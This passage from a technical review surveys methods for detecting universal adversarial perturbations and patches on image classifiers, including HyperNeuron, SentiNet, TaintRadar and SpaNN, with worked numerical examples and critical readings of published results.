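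But Wang and colleagues list no universal perturbations among their test attacks, so how well the method detects them is unknown. It may detect them well, because universal perturbations usually need a larger budget. In the supplement to *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2025), a detector whose forged noise came from attacks with a budget of 4 achieved an AUC of 0.9994 against attacks with a budget of 8, compared with 0.951 for a budget of 2. However, Wang and colleagues forge noise in pieces of 32 by 32 pixels and join them to fill a larger image, so the noise lacks the larger shapes that universal patterns can contain, including the recognisable parts of birds and dogs that Park and colleagues saw.

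The layout of the noise matters. When Wang and colleagues omitted the step that limits the noise to edges, the AUC for one attack based on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, fell from 0.922 to 0.523. The defender no longer needs examples of the attack, but the forged noise still has to resemble it in some respects.

The detector also depends on the clean images used for training. According to the supplement, a detector trained on CIFAR-10 had AUCs of 0.40 to 0.43 on ImageNet images, which is worse than guessing. Training on ImageNet images brought the AUC back to about 0.99, even when the noise statistics still came from CIFAR-10. Clean images from the system's own cameras may therefore matter more to an operator than an up-to-date collection of attacks.

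## Finding it in the network's internal activations

The detectors described so far need samples of perturbations or imitations of them. HyperNeuron, which Co and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead checks whether parts of the network respond much more strongly to an input than they usually do. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a universal perturbation dominates the image it is added to, and if so, it should cause such strong responses.

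### How HyperNeuron scores an image

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers (activations) that measure how strongly the filter responds at each position. HyperNeuron monitors one layer and works in four steps.

1. It reduces each feature map to one number, either the mean or the standard deviation of its activations.
2. It converts this number, a, to a z-score, z = (a − μ)/σ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a over a set of trusted clean images.
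3. It averages the highest z-scores in the layer.
4. It flags the image if this average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose that a layer has five feature maps and that HyperNeuron uses their means and averages the two highest z-scores.

| Feature map | μ | σ | Clean image: a | Clean image: z | Perturbed image: a | Perturbed image: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
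| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.28 | −0.4 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0.0 |

The clean image scores (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and the perturbed image scores (4.0 + 3.0)/2 = 3.5. If 5% of trusted clean images score above 1.9, a threshold of 1.9 gives a 5% false-alarm rate, and HyperNeuron flags only the perturbed image. The z-scores matter because some maps vary more than others. Map 3 is 0.20 above its mean in the clean image, which is one standard deviation, but the same rise in map 2 is four standard deviations. Averaging all five z-scores would give the perturbed image only 1.5, because three maps hardly react to the pattern.

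Real layers are much larger. ResNet50 has 16 blocks of layers, numbered 1.0 to 4.2, and block 3.0 produces 1,024 feature maps of 14 by 14 positions. The first step reduces these 200,704 activations to 1,024 numbers, so the method needs little memory and time. With so many maps, even a clean image will have some high z-scores by chance. If the maps were independent and normally distributed, the top 1% of z-scores would average about 2.7, so the threshold has to be set using clean images.

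Co and colleagues computed μ and σ from 50,000 training images, 50 for each ImageNet class. They repeated the evaluation with ten different sets of images and found no significant variation. Because the score uses only the highest z-scores, it would miss a pattern that worked mainly by lowering activations.

### Choosing the layer and the statistic

HyperNeuron needs attack samples only to choose the layer, the statistic and the share of z-scores to average. Co and colleagues generated them with SGD-Layer, an attack that computes a universal perturbation to maximise the activations of a chosen layer. They ran it once for each of the 16 blocks, then measured the AUC of all 32 combinations of block and statistic against the resulting perturbations. The mean activations of block 3.0, in the middle of the network, gave the highest average AUC. For patches covering 16% of the image, the best combination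 was the standard deviation in block 4.2, the last block. The patch results may be slightly optimistic, because they chose the patch setting using the same kind of patch they later tested it on.

The difference in statistic probably comes from how much of the image each perturbation covers. A mask covers the whole image, so it can raise a filter's response almost everywhere, which increases the mean of the feature map but doesn't necessarily change its standard deviation. A patch raises the response in only a few places. A feature map in block 4.2 has 49 positions. If a patch raises the response at eight of them by 3 and the map is otherwise uniform, the mean rises by only 0.5, while the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.1.

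Co and colleagues suggest that a patch has to rely on high-level features, which remain recognisable when the patch moves or turns, and that the final layers represent these features. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) provide independent support in *Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*. They found that universal patches usually produce very large feature vectors deep in common convolutional networks, and built a defence that limits the vectors' length. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) reports that universal noise and universal patches behave very differently even when optimised for the same objective.

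It is less clear why masks are easiest to detect in a middle block. Borkar, Heide and Karam, in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, found that universal perturbations disrupt some filters much more than others, especially in early layers. This supports using only the highest z-scores, but it might also suggest observing an earlier block. But early activations may vary more between clean photographs, and the same disruption would then produce lower z-scores.

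### Results on photographs

Co and colleagues tested HyperNeuron on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It achieved an AUC of 0.95 against a mask computed on ResNet50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 and a fooling rate of 83.5%. It also performed well against masks computed on other networks, including VGG16 and versions of ResNet50 trained on images with altered textures. Masks made from Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture, needed much larger budgets to cause many errors, and HyperNeuron detected them easily at those budgets.

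HyperNeuron could detect fairly small patches. For three target classes, its AUC was above 0.9 whenever the patch covered at least 8% of the image. At 4%, where the patches were less effective, the AUC was at least 0.8.

Across these attacks, perturbations with high fooling rates tended to have high AUCs, which Co and colleagues call a "detectability-universality trade-off". Part of this trend is due to perturbation strength, an effect Goel and Moulin also measured. There was no such trend among five targeted masks with the same budget of 10. The most successful mask, which made the network label 86.3% of images "jigsaw puzzle", had the lowest AUC, 0.940, while the least successful, for "palace", succeeded on 70.6% and had an AUC of 0.970. These are the best AUCs for each mask, presumably across layers, so a detector fixed to one layer might do worse.

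Co and colleagues ran two detectors together to cover both forms of attack, and flagged an image if either score exceeded its threshold. They set each threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives the average rates at which attacks succeed undetected and the share of clean images that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

| | No detector | Block 3.0, mean | Block 4.2, standard deviation | Both |
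|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected success, masks | 80.3% | 14.4% | 78.9% | 13.5% |
| Undetected success, patches | 88.7% | 86.6% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Clean images accepted and correctly classified | 76.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% | 72.9% |

Co and colleagues define these rates ambiguously, but the clean figures show that the denominator is all clean images, including flagged ones. If it were only the unflagged images, accuracy with the block 3.0 detector could not have dropped to 73.6%. Even if ResNet50 classified all of the flagged 5% correctly, accuracy on the rest would still be 74.9%. The parallel definition for perturbed images presumably works the same way.

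With both detectors running, about one in six of the masked images that fool ResNet50 and about one in eight of the patched ones go undetected. Neither detector can replace the other. The block 3.0 detector flagged only about 2% of the misclassified patched images, less than its false-alarm rate on clean images, so an operator who expected only masks and ran it alone would have almost no protection against patches. Running both detectors lowers clean performance by 3.2 percentage points and adds less than a millisecond per image. These results are for attackers who do not try to evade detection.

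### Results on web pages

Perceptual ad-blockers identify advertisements by their appearance on the rendered page. Co and colleagues tested one based on the object detector YOLOv3, using screenshots of 225 web pages. Without an attack, it found 80% of the advertisements. They then computed a small mask and tiled it over each page, either to make the ad-blocker miss advertisements or to make it detect many false ones.

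Both attacks worked at very low budgets. The hiding attack halved the number of advertisements found at a budget of 1, and the flooding attack doubled it at 0.3. (On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, rounding to whole pixel values would erase a change of 0.3, so the flooding result may not apply to ordinary image files.) HyperNeuron still detected both attacks with AUCs above 0.99, using the mean activations of any one of four layers.

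This is better evidence for the link between fooling rate and AUC than the ImageNet results, because the perturbations were tiny, so size alone cannot explain why they were both effective and detectable. But web pages are probably an easy case, since they resemble one another more than photographs do, and a tiled mask repeats the same disturbance across the page. A set of 225 pages is also too small to show how the detector would perform at a very low false-alarm rate, because a single false alarm amounts to 0.4%.

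### Rejecting inputs and correcting them

Co and colleagues also compared HyperNeuron with two defences that try to give every input a correct label. One is Selective Feature Regeneration, the method of Borkar and colleagues, which repairs the feature maps that a perturbation is most likely to disturb. To find these maps, it uses a bound on the change that a perturbation can cause in a filter's output:

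‖e‖∞ ≤ ‖W‖₁ ‖r‖∞

Here r is the change in the filter's input, e is the resulting change in its output, W contains the filter's weights, and ‖W‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. If a filter has weights 0.5, −1 and 2 and no input changes by more than 10, the output changes by at most 3.5 × 10 = 35. The output can therefore change more in filters with larger weights.

To test the ranking, Borkar and colleagues removed the perturbation's effect from the half of the first-layer filters with the largest sums. On 1,000 perturbed images, CaffeNet's accuracy rose from 10% to 56%, close to its 58% on the clean versions. A deployed system doesn't have the clean activations, so the defence uses small trained networks to estimate them from the perturbed ones. It adds these networks to at most six layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. On ResNet-152, the defence raised accuracy on masked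 images from 27.0% to 76.1%, compared with 79% for the undefended network on clean images.

The same tests gave worse results for the Perturbation Rectifying Network, whose detector the previous section described. Borkar and colleagues used a set of images, half of them perturbed, and measured accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on clean images. The detector and rectifier together achieved 95.2% on CaffeNet but only 69.0% on VGG-16, where the unprotected network achieved 68.1%. When they raised the limit on the perturbation's size from 10 to 15 without retraining the system, its CaffeNet figure dropped to 60.4%. The combined performance of detection and correction appears to depend on the network and on how close the perturbations are in size to those used for training.

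The other defence in the comparison is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images. Co and colleagues used a fast version based on per-input perturbations with a budget of 4.

| ResNet models on ImageNet | No defence | Selective Feature Regeneration | Adversarial training | HyperNeuron, both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected success, masks | 80.3% | 29.8% | 48.7% | 13.5% |
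| Undetected success, patches | 88.7% | 38.4% | 78.9% | 11.1% |
| Clean performance | 76.1% | 75.5% | 53.8% | 72.9% |

HyperNeuron has the lowest undetected success rates, but the scoring method gives it an advantage. A correcting defence has to label every input, so even perfect correction leaves the errors the network makes on clean images. For Selective Feature Regeneration, those errors are 24.5%, so masks add only about 5 percentage points. HyperNeuron can avoid an error by rejecting the image, and a detector that rejected every perturbed image would score zero without labelling any of them.

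Selective Feature Regeneration correctly labels 70% of the masked images. HyperNeuron leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so a system using it can correctly label at most the 20% that ResNet50 already gets right, and it returns no label for at least 67%. The system mislabels a smaller share of masked images (13.5%) than of clean ones (between 17% and 22%) because it labels so few masked images.

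Whether correction or detection is better depends on how harmful it is to leave an input without a label. As Co and colleagues acknowledge, correction has the advantage when the network is nearly perfect on clean images or when intervening is expensive. With detection, an operator learns that an attack is under way and which source the inputs come from. The two can also be combined, as in Akhtar and colleagues' system.

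The comparison is weaker evidence about adversarial training in general, because the version tested didn't use universal perturbations in training, unlike the method of Shafahi and colleagues. The masks added little to the adversarially trained network's error, but its accuracy on clean images was too low for it to be useful.

### TwinNet

An earlier detector, *TwinNet* (Ruan and Dai, 2018), also uses internal activations but learns from perturbed images as well as clean ones. It adds a second, "shadow" classifier trained on activations from near the end of the protected network, and uses the two classifiers together to identify and reject perturbed inputs.

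Across six networks, *TwinNet* detected between 66.6% (VGG-F) and 76.8% (VGG-16) of perturbed images, with false-alarm rates between 6.0% and 6.5%. It was also fairly robust to perturbations made for other networks. Detection rates there ranged from 67.8% to 76.5% for four of the source networks but dropped to 58.8% for VGG-F.

Ruan and Dai also report that the fooling rate fell, for example from 78.9% to 26.7% on GoogLeNet. But the second number is exactly the share of perturbed images that TwinNet missed, and the same is true for the other five networks. If the tests included perturbed images that didn't fool the network, the share that both fooled it and went undetected would be lower than reported.

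Masks had an undetected success rate of 13.5% against HyperNeuron, at a similar false-alarm rate, which suggests better detection. The experiments used different networks and perturbations, so they do not show how much better it is.

### Comparing one layer with another

HyperNeuron detects unusually strong activations in a chosen layer. Some newer detectors instead check whether the activations of different layers are consistent with each other. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, propose that a perturbation's effect grows abruptly at a few points in the network. They compared clean images with altered copies and measured how much the difference between each pair grew from one layer to the next. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, the growth exceeded the normal range at some point in the network for 87.5% of adversarial copies, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly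 altered ones. For adversarial copies, the largest jump accounted for 70% of the total growth on average.

A deployed detector doesn't have the clean copy. Yun and colleagues therefore train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. If a perturbation makes the layers inconsistent, some reconstructions should have large errors. For n reconstructed layers, the score is

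RT = (ln n − H) × ln ē

where ē is the average error and H is the entropy of the errors after conversion to proportions, which measures how evenly they are spread. The first factor is zero when all the errors are equal and approaches ln n when one layer dominates. With four layers, it therefore ranges from 0 to about 1.39. A pattern that disturbed every layer equally would score zero on this measure, however large the errors were.

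A second score measures how much small, learned changes to the image alter the output relative to the internal features. Yun and colleagues use clean images to convert both scores to a common scale, then square and add them. Neither score needs adversarial examples for training.

The combined detector performed well on per-input attacks. On ImageNet, it had AUCs of 0.976, 0.9999 and 0.912 against three standard attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, it detected between 84.8% and 99.3% of perturbed images, depending on the attack. The results for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, are inconsistent. Yun and colleagues report an AUC of 0.9999 in one experiment, but in another the detector missed 6% of the perturbed images at a false-alarm rate of 50%, so its AUC there could not exceed 0.97.

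The additional networks can be small. The main version for CIFAR-10 adds about 1.5 times as many parameters as the classifier, and a version with 0.24 times as many still achieved an AUC of 0.996 against one standard attack on CIFAR-100. But ordinary changes in image quality can cause many false alarms. With a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector flagged 35% of harmless images with added noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Resetting the threshold on images with the same defect brought the rate back to about 5%.

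Yun and colleagues did not test universal perturbations, and the result is hard to predict. Universal perturbations are larger, which should make them easier to detect, but the layers' responses to their features may be consistent enough with one another for the reconstruction to succeed.

### Vision transformers

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of HyperNeuron on a vision transformer. The algorithm would be easy to adapt. The transformer ViT-B/16 represents an image as 197 vectors of 768 numbers, and one could average each of the 768 numbers over the vectors, as HyperNeuron averages over the positions in a feature map. It is unknown whether universal perturbations would raise these averages enough to be detected, and in which layer. This matters in practice because universal attacks now target newer models too. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), for example, describes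 universal masks and patches for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

Attacks can also leave traces inside transformers. Yun and colleagues adapted their method to ViT-B/16 and, again testing per-input attacks, obtained AUCs of 0.907 to 0.9999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.845 to 0.9999 on CIFAR-100. *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (2023) also found that adversarial perturbations affect a transformer's internal vectors. *Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used attention, the weights with which a transformer combines information from different parts of an image. Adversarial examples changed which regions received the most attention, and a detector trained on this difference had an AUC above 0.95 for each of six common attacks.

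The closest parallel to a universal patch is a backdoor trigger, which also works on many inputs. *DetectViT* (2026) detects backdoors by comparing attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention weights within a layer. Its signals tended to be strongest in the deeper layers. HyperNeuron's best results for patches came from the last block of a convolutional network, so a deep layer would be a reasonable place to start looking for patches in a transformer.

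## Altering the input and watching the prediction

The detectors in the previous sections examine an image as it arrives. Another group alters the image slightly, runs the network again and compares the two predictions. The premise is that small changes affect a prediction caused by a perturbation differently from one caused by the scene. A network can usually still recognise a dog after mild compression, or when something covers a corner of the picture, because many parts of the image support the label "dog". A prediction caused by a perturbation may instead depend on exact pixel values or on one small region.

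### Comparing two outputs

Xu, Evans and Qi introduced the best-known method of this kind, feature squeezing, in 2017. A squeezer is a simple operation that discards fine detail, such as blurring the image or reducing the number of colour levels. The network processes both the original image x and the squeezed image s(x), and returns a probability for every class each time. The detector's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities:

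δ = ‖p(x) − p(s(x))‖₁

The score δ is 0 if the outputs are identical and cannot exceed 2. The detector flags the image if δ is above a threshold set on clean images. VisionGuard (2020) follows the same procedure with lossy compression, as used in JPEG files, and flags an image if the two output distributions diverge too far.

The following hypothetical example has three classes: dog, cat and toaster. All three images show a dog.

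| Image | Output before squeezing | Output after squeezing | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.76, 0.18, 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Fragile perturbation | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.30, 0.05 | 1.10 |
| Stable perturbation | 0.02, 0.03, 0.95 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.93 | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches the fragile perturbation and misses the stable one, which scores even lower than the clean image.

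Many per-input perturbations are fragile. DeepFool, for example, moves an image only just across the decision boundary, so a little rounding can push it back. Universal perturbations are larger and have to work on images the attacker never saw, so there is less reason to expect them to be fragile.

A universal mask may survive a reduction in the number of colour levels because rounding can preserve the average change it makes to pixels. With 4 bits per colour, there are 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If a mask adds 10 to a pixel, rounding to the nearest level either removes the change or enlarges it to 17. When pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, the change is enlarged at about 59% of pixels and removed at the rest, so the average is still 10. The mask would therefore keep nearly all of its effect on a linear classifier. Deep networks are not linear,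 but the same averaging should help a mask keep its effect on them too.

### A test on edge networks

Cameras and other small devices often run depthwise-separable networks, which save computation by filtering each channel separately before combining the results. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) compares two such networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, with the more conventional ResNet50. The researchers attacked 500 images with the fast gradient sign method, a per-input attack, then applied six kinds of preprocessing, including blurring, JPEG compression and colour reduction.

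Preprocessing was poor at recovering the correct labels. With the weakest attack, the best setting restored 52.2% of labels on ResNet50, 26.0% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. With stronger attacks, recovery on MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%.

Mukta and colleagues argue that the same operations could still help detect attacks. On EfficientNetB0, preprocessing reduced accuracy on clean images by 8.2 to 44.8 percentage points, depending on the setting, and restored the correct prediction for almost none of the attacked images. They propose using this difference as a detection signal by flagging inputs whose outputs change a lot, as feature squeezing does.

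The proposal conflicts with the evidence for it. If clean outputs change and attacked outputs stay the same, a rule that flags large changes will mostly flag clean images. The networks had classified all 500 images correctly beforehand, so any drop in clean accuracy comes from images whose labels changed. A detector that flagged changed labels would have a false-alarm rate of at least 8.2% on EfficientNetB0, and 44.8% with the strongest median filter. Flagging unchanged labels instead would not help much, because even with that filter it would wrongly flag 55.2% of clean images.

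It is also unclear whether preprocessing left the attacked outputs unchanged. Mukta and colleagues counted how often it restored the correct label, which would miss any output that moved from one wrong label to another. They measured neither δ on attacked images nor a detection rate at any threshold.

A simple scaling error may explain the EfficientNetB0 results. The measured difference between its clean and attacked images was very large and did not change with attack strength. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling of its inputs and exclude the measurement. But wrongly scaled images may also have reached the classifier, which would explain why it failed on nearly all of them at every attack strength and why no preprocessing helped. The study supports the claim that preprocessing is an unreliable way to recover labels, but its case for detection remains a proposal.

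### Perturbations that survive the change

The tests of feature squeezing that Mukta and colleagues list also used per-input attacks. For universal perturbations, the most relevant evidence comes from research on attacks. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, consider an attacker whose pattern changes before it reaches the network, for example when weather alters the contrast of a pattern on a transparent sticker over the camera lens. They optimise the pattern to remain effective on average over many random transformations and many images.

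To measure robustness, Xu and Singh make 738 randomly transformed versions of the pattern and add each one to 1,000 ImageNet test images. The robust success rate is the share of versions that still fool the network, Inception-v3, on more than 60% of the images.

| Transformation of the pattern | Standard universal perturbation | Robust universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 20° | 0.0% | 93.2% |
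| Shift by up to 2 pixels each way | 35.9% | 97.1% |
| Small changes of scale, angle and brightness | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| Five kinds of change combined | 0.0% | 86.4% |

Standard universal perturbations are evidently sensitive to geometric changes, which partly supports the premise. They may still keep some of their effect, because a version that fools 59% of images counts as a failure here. Park and colleagues found that targeted universal patterns kept part of their effect when shifted, although they used a different measure.

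The attacker does not need to know which transformation to expect. When Xu and Singh trained a pattern on random combinations of general distortions of colour, space and frequency, 73.3% of JPEG-compressed versions passed the 60% mark, as did 90.4% of versions with changed contrast and 69.2% of pixelated versions. A pattern trained only to survive fog passed the mark in 95.2% of fog versions but only 3.9% of JPEG versions.

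These experiments transform the pattern before adding it to the image, whereas a detector transforms the scene and the pattern together. For linear operations such as blurring, resizing and shifting, the pattern ends up the same either way (ignoring the clipping of extreme values), because

s(x + δ) = s(x) + s(δ)

where δ now stands for the pattern. The scene changes as well, however, and a blurred photograph might be easier or harder to overwhelm. JPEG compression and colour reduction involve rounding, so the equation holds only approximately for them. Xu and Singh also count any wrong label as a success, and a label that changes from one error to another would still raise an alarm. This may be uncommon, since universal perturbations tend to push images into a few dominant labels.

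Their results undermine the assumption that an image is safe if its prediction stays stable, although they do not give a detection rate for feature squeezing or VisionGuard. A large change in the output is a reason for suspicion, but a small change may mean either that the image is clean or that it contains a perturbation strong enough to survive the alteration. The second possibility fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that a universal perturbation acts as a dominant feature and the image as noise, which should make the perturbation hard to remove by slightly degrading the image.

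### Transplanting the suspicious region

A patch occupies one small region, so a detector can target that region instead of compressing the whole picture. SentiNet, which Chou, Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2018, cuts out the region that seems to determine the prediction and pastes it onto other images. If the network then gives those images the same label, the region may be a universal patch.

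1. SentiNet divides the image into segments and classifies them separately, to find out which other classes might be present.
2. It uses the network's gradients to compute a heat map of the positions that most support the predicted label. It removes positions that also support the other classes, which leaves the suspicious region.
3. It pastes this region onto a set of clean test images and counts how many of them receive the suspicious label.
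4. It fills a region of the same shape with a harmless pattern, such as noise, pastes it onto the same images and records the network's average confidence.
5. It compares the two numbers with those obtained from clean images, and flags the image if it lies beyond a boundary curve fitted to them.

The fourth step is necessary because an ordinary object, pasted onto other photographs, can also make the network give them that object's label. Suppose a large dog, cut from one photograph and pasted onto 100 others, makes the network label 70 of them "dog". Replacing the dog with noise reduces the average confidence to 0.3, so the region covers most of what was in those photographs and the "dog" labels are not surprising. Now suppose a small patch makes the network label 96 of the photographs "toaster", while noise in its place leaves the average confidence at 0.85. Most of each original object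 is still visible, yet the patch overrides it. A small but distinctive real object could have a similar effect, which is one likely source of false alarms.

SentiNet needs clean images but no samples of attacks. It tests universality more directly than the other detectors described so far, because it checks whether the region changes the prediction on many inputs, while HyperNeuron and the correlation tests look for traces that a universal perturbation should leave. In this form, it cannot be applied to masks, because a mask covers the whole image and leaves no region to cut out.

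Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, reproduced SentiNet on VGG16 and measured a detection rate of 98.1% on adversarial patches, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The rates that Co and colleagues report imply that HyperNeuron, using block 4.2, flagged about 87% of the patched images that fooled ResNet50, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The two experiments used different networks and patches, so the size of SentiNet's apparent advantage means little. SentiNet runs the network on many composite images for each input, whereas HyperNeuron uses activations that the network computes anyway.

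Li and colleagues then varied how universal the patches were by making them from 1, 4 or 16 images. They intended all the patches to produce the label "toaster" and placed them in the bottom right corner of 400 new pictures. Patch size appears to be width relative to the image. The table gives detection rates for the pictures on which the attack succeeded, and includes TaintRadar, the detector that Li and colleagues propose.

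| Images used to make the patch | SentiNet, size 0.3 | TaintRadar, size 0.3 | SentiNet, size 0.4 | TaintRadar, size 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 98% | 57% | 92% |
| 4 | 99% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| 16 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

At these sizes, SentiNet worked almost perfectly on patches made from several images and much less well on those made from one. This is expected from its design, because a patch fitted to a single image makes the network give its label to fewer others. On the patches made from several images, SentiNet was about as good as TaintRadar or slightly better. With smaller patches, of size 0.2, it detected only 78% of those made from 4 images and 88% of those made from 16, compared with 99% and 98% for TaintRadar. Li and colleagues explain that patches this small are less likely to fool the network on most of the test images. TaintRadar's false-alarm rate was somewhat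 higher, at 6.25%.

SentiNet's limits are clearest in face recognition. Li and colleagues generated adversarial spectacles that made a network mistake particular people for someone else. SentiNet flagged 0.7% of 978 images with these spectacles, compared with 2% of clean images. The spectacles had almost no effect when pasted onto other faces. They are not universal perturbations as defined here, so the failure doesn't count against SentiNet as a detector of universal patches. An operator who is also worried about attacks by particular people would need another method.

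### Covering the region

TaintRadar covers the suspicious region in the original image. If the prediction depended on a patch, the predicted label should fall far down the network's ranking of classes. But covering the most important region of a clean image can have the same effect, because that region often contains the object. TaintRadar therefore looks for a smaller region, using the fact that a patch also has to suppress the labels that the rest of the image supports.

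1. It uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to find the region that supports the predicted label and suppresses the others.
2. It covers this region and runs the network again. The K labels whose scores rise most are the ones that the region had suppressed.
3. For each of these labels, it computes a map of the positions that suppress it, and keeps the positions above 15% of the map's maximum.
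4. It covers only the positions that all K maps have in common, and runs the network once more.
5. It flags the image if the original label falls in the ranking by more than a set number of places.

For a label l, the suppression map is

Sˡ = max(0, −Σₖ wₖˡ Aₖ)

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖˡ is the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that map. Suppose that there are two feature maps with weights −0.5 and 0.2 for the label "banana". At a position on the patch, where the activations are 6 and 1, the map has the value 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. On the banana, where they are 1 and 4, the sum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the map is zero there.

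In a patched image, the maps for different labels should coincide on the patch, because the patch suppresses everything else in the scene. In a clean image, different parts of the object suppress different labels (a cat's ear may count against one and its tail against another), so the maps overlap little and TaintRadar covers almost nothing.

In the VGG16 experiments, Li and colleagues used nine labels and a limit of two places. They chose both values to give about 6% false alarms on 200 clean images, then measured 6.25% on 400 others. Patches in random positions were slightly harder to detect than those in the corner, because they sometimes hid the main object and left less evidence for the other labels. For patches of size 0.3, the detection rate in random positions was still between 94% and 98%. The rate was 91.5% for two copies of a patch in opposite corners, 92.3% for star-shaped patches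 and 90.5% for lightning-shaped patches.

TaintRadar also worked on a printed patch. Li and colleagues filmed five videos of a banana with the patch beside it and five without. VGG16 labelled 598 of the 600 patched frames "toaster", and TaintRadar flagged 88.6% of these. It raised one false alarm in 600 clean frames, but frames of the same banana are so similar that this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate elsewhere.

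TaintRadar detected 73.4% of the images with adversarial spectacles, with 5.5% false alarms. It did worse than on ImageNet, partly because the region it found on clean faces was relatively large. Li and colleagues expect it to have trouble with stickers on road signs as well. Classifiers often receive road signs as images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and the last convolutional layer is too coarse to locate a few altered pixels.

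### Several patches at once

Covering a region reveals a patch only if the prediction changes. When an image contains two patches that both cause the error, the error can persist after a detector covers one of them. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) measured this effect by comparing their own detector with two others, Themis and Jedi, that cover suspicious areas and check whether the output changes. Themis looks for areas where many positions in the first layer respond strongly, while Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually varied.

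SpaNN does not alter the image or wait for the prediction to change. It alters its own definition of a strong response and records how the pattern of strong responses develops. It first adds up the outputs of all filters in an early layer, which gives a single grid of numbers. It then marks every position whose value is at least a fraction β of the maximum, for 20 values of β from 0 to 0.95. For each β, a clustering algorithm groups adjacent marked positions, and SpaNN records four quantities:

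- the number of marked positions
- the number of clusters
- the average distance between points within a cluster
- how much that distance varies between clusters

A small network uses the resulting 80 numbers to detect whether the image contains a patch. As β increases, scattered responses to the scene disappear, while a dense patch tends to remain as a compact group. Using all the thresholds also avoids the need to choose one that suits every dataset.

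On ImageNet with ResNet50, the researchers trained SpaNN with single patches on 2% of the validation images and tested it on the rest. Each patch measured 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives accuracy over clean images and successful attacks.

| Number of patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 57.8% | 80.0% |

Themis was slightly better than SpaNN with one patch but much worse with two. On single patches that had failed to fool the network, its accuracy was only 59.2%, compared with 96.4% for SpaNN. When an attack fails, the prediction is already correct, so covering the patch does not change it. Co and colleagues recommend that operators notice failed attempts, but operators cannot rely on tests that look for a changed prediction to do this.

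Most of this evidence concerns patches computed separately for each image. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested a universal patch intended to make ResNet50 classify images as an electric guitar, and SpaNN still performed well with one, two and four copies. The patch was weak, though, since a single copy caused errors on only 21.5% of images.

The tests on person detection are more informative about universal attacks. In these tests, SpaNN protected the object detector YOLOv2 from patches that hide people from it. The researchers trained SpaNN on one universal patch and tested it on another that looked more natural. With one patch per object, its accuracy on successful attacks was 90.2% on INRIA, a collection of photographs of people, and 86.1% on Pascal VOC, a broader collection. With two patches, it was 95.1% and 91.2%. The lower accuracy with one patch may be due to the unfamiliar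 pattern, the different network or both.

SpaNN has to be retrained for each network and dataset. It can be trained without attack samples if random numbers replace the patched examples. On ImageNet, this version reached 93.8% accuracy on single patches with 20 thresholds, compared with 96.6% for the ordinary version. It was much less reliable on Pascal VOC, where its accuracy on the natural-looking patch was 71.7%. The clustering features evidently separate clean images from some patches, but not all, even when training includes no attack samples.

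### Repairing the image instead

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for embedded devices that searches for patches but does not decide whether an image is under attack. It processes the image in three stages before the network receives it.

PatchBlock first divides the image into overlapping windows, with 50 pixels as the preferred size. It then measures how closely the pixel values in each window are related to those in neighbouring windows, using mutual information:

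I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The mutual information between two windows is zero if the values in one give no information about the values in the other, and it rises as they become more predictable from each other. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found abnormally high mutual information where windows overlapped a patch. An isolation forest then looks for unusual windows by repeatedly splitting them into groups according to their values. A window that ends up alone after only a few splits is probably an outlier. PatchBlock speeds up the search by choosing splits that separate the values well instead of random ones.

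In the last stage, PatchBlock simplifies the most unusual windows with singular value decomposition, which represents a block of pixels as a sum of simple patterns ordered by importance. It keeps the strongest patterns, which account for 85 to 90% of the information, and puts the simplified window back into the image. This step aims to remove the detail that makes the patch effective while preserving as much of the scene as possible.

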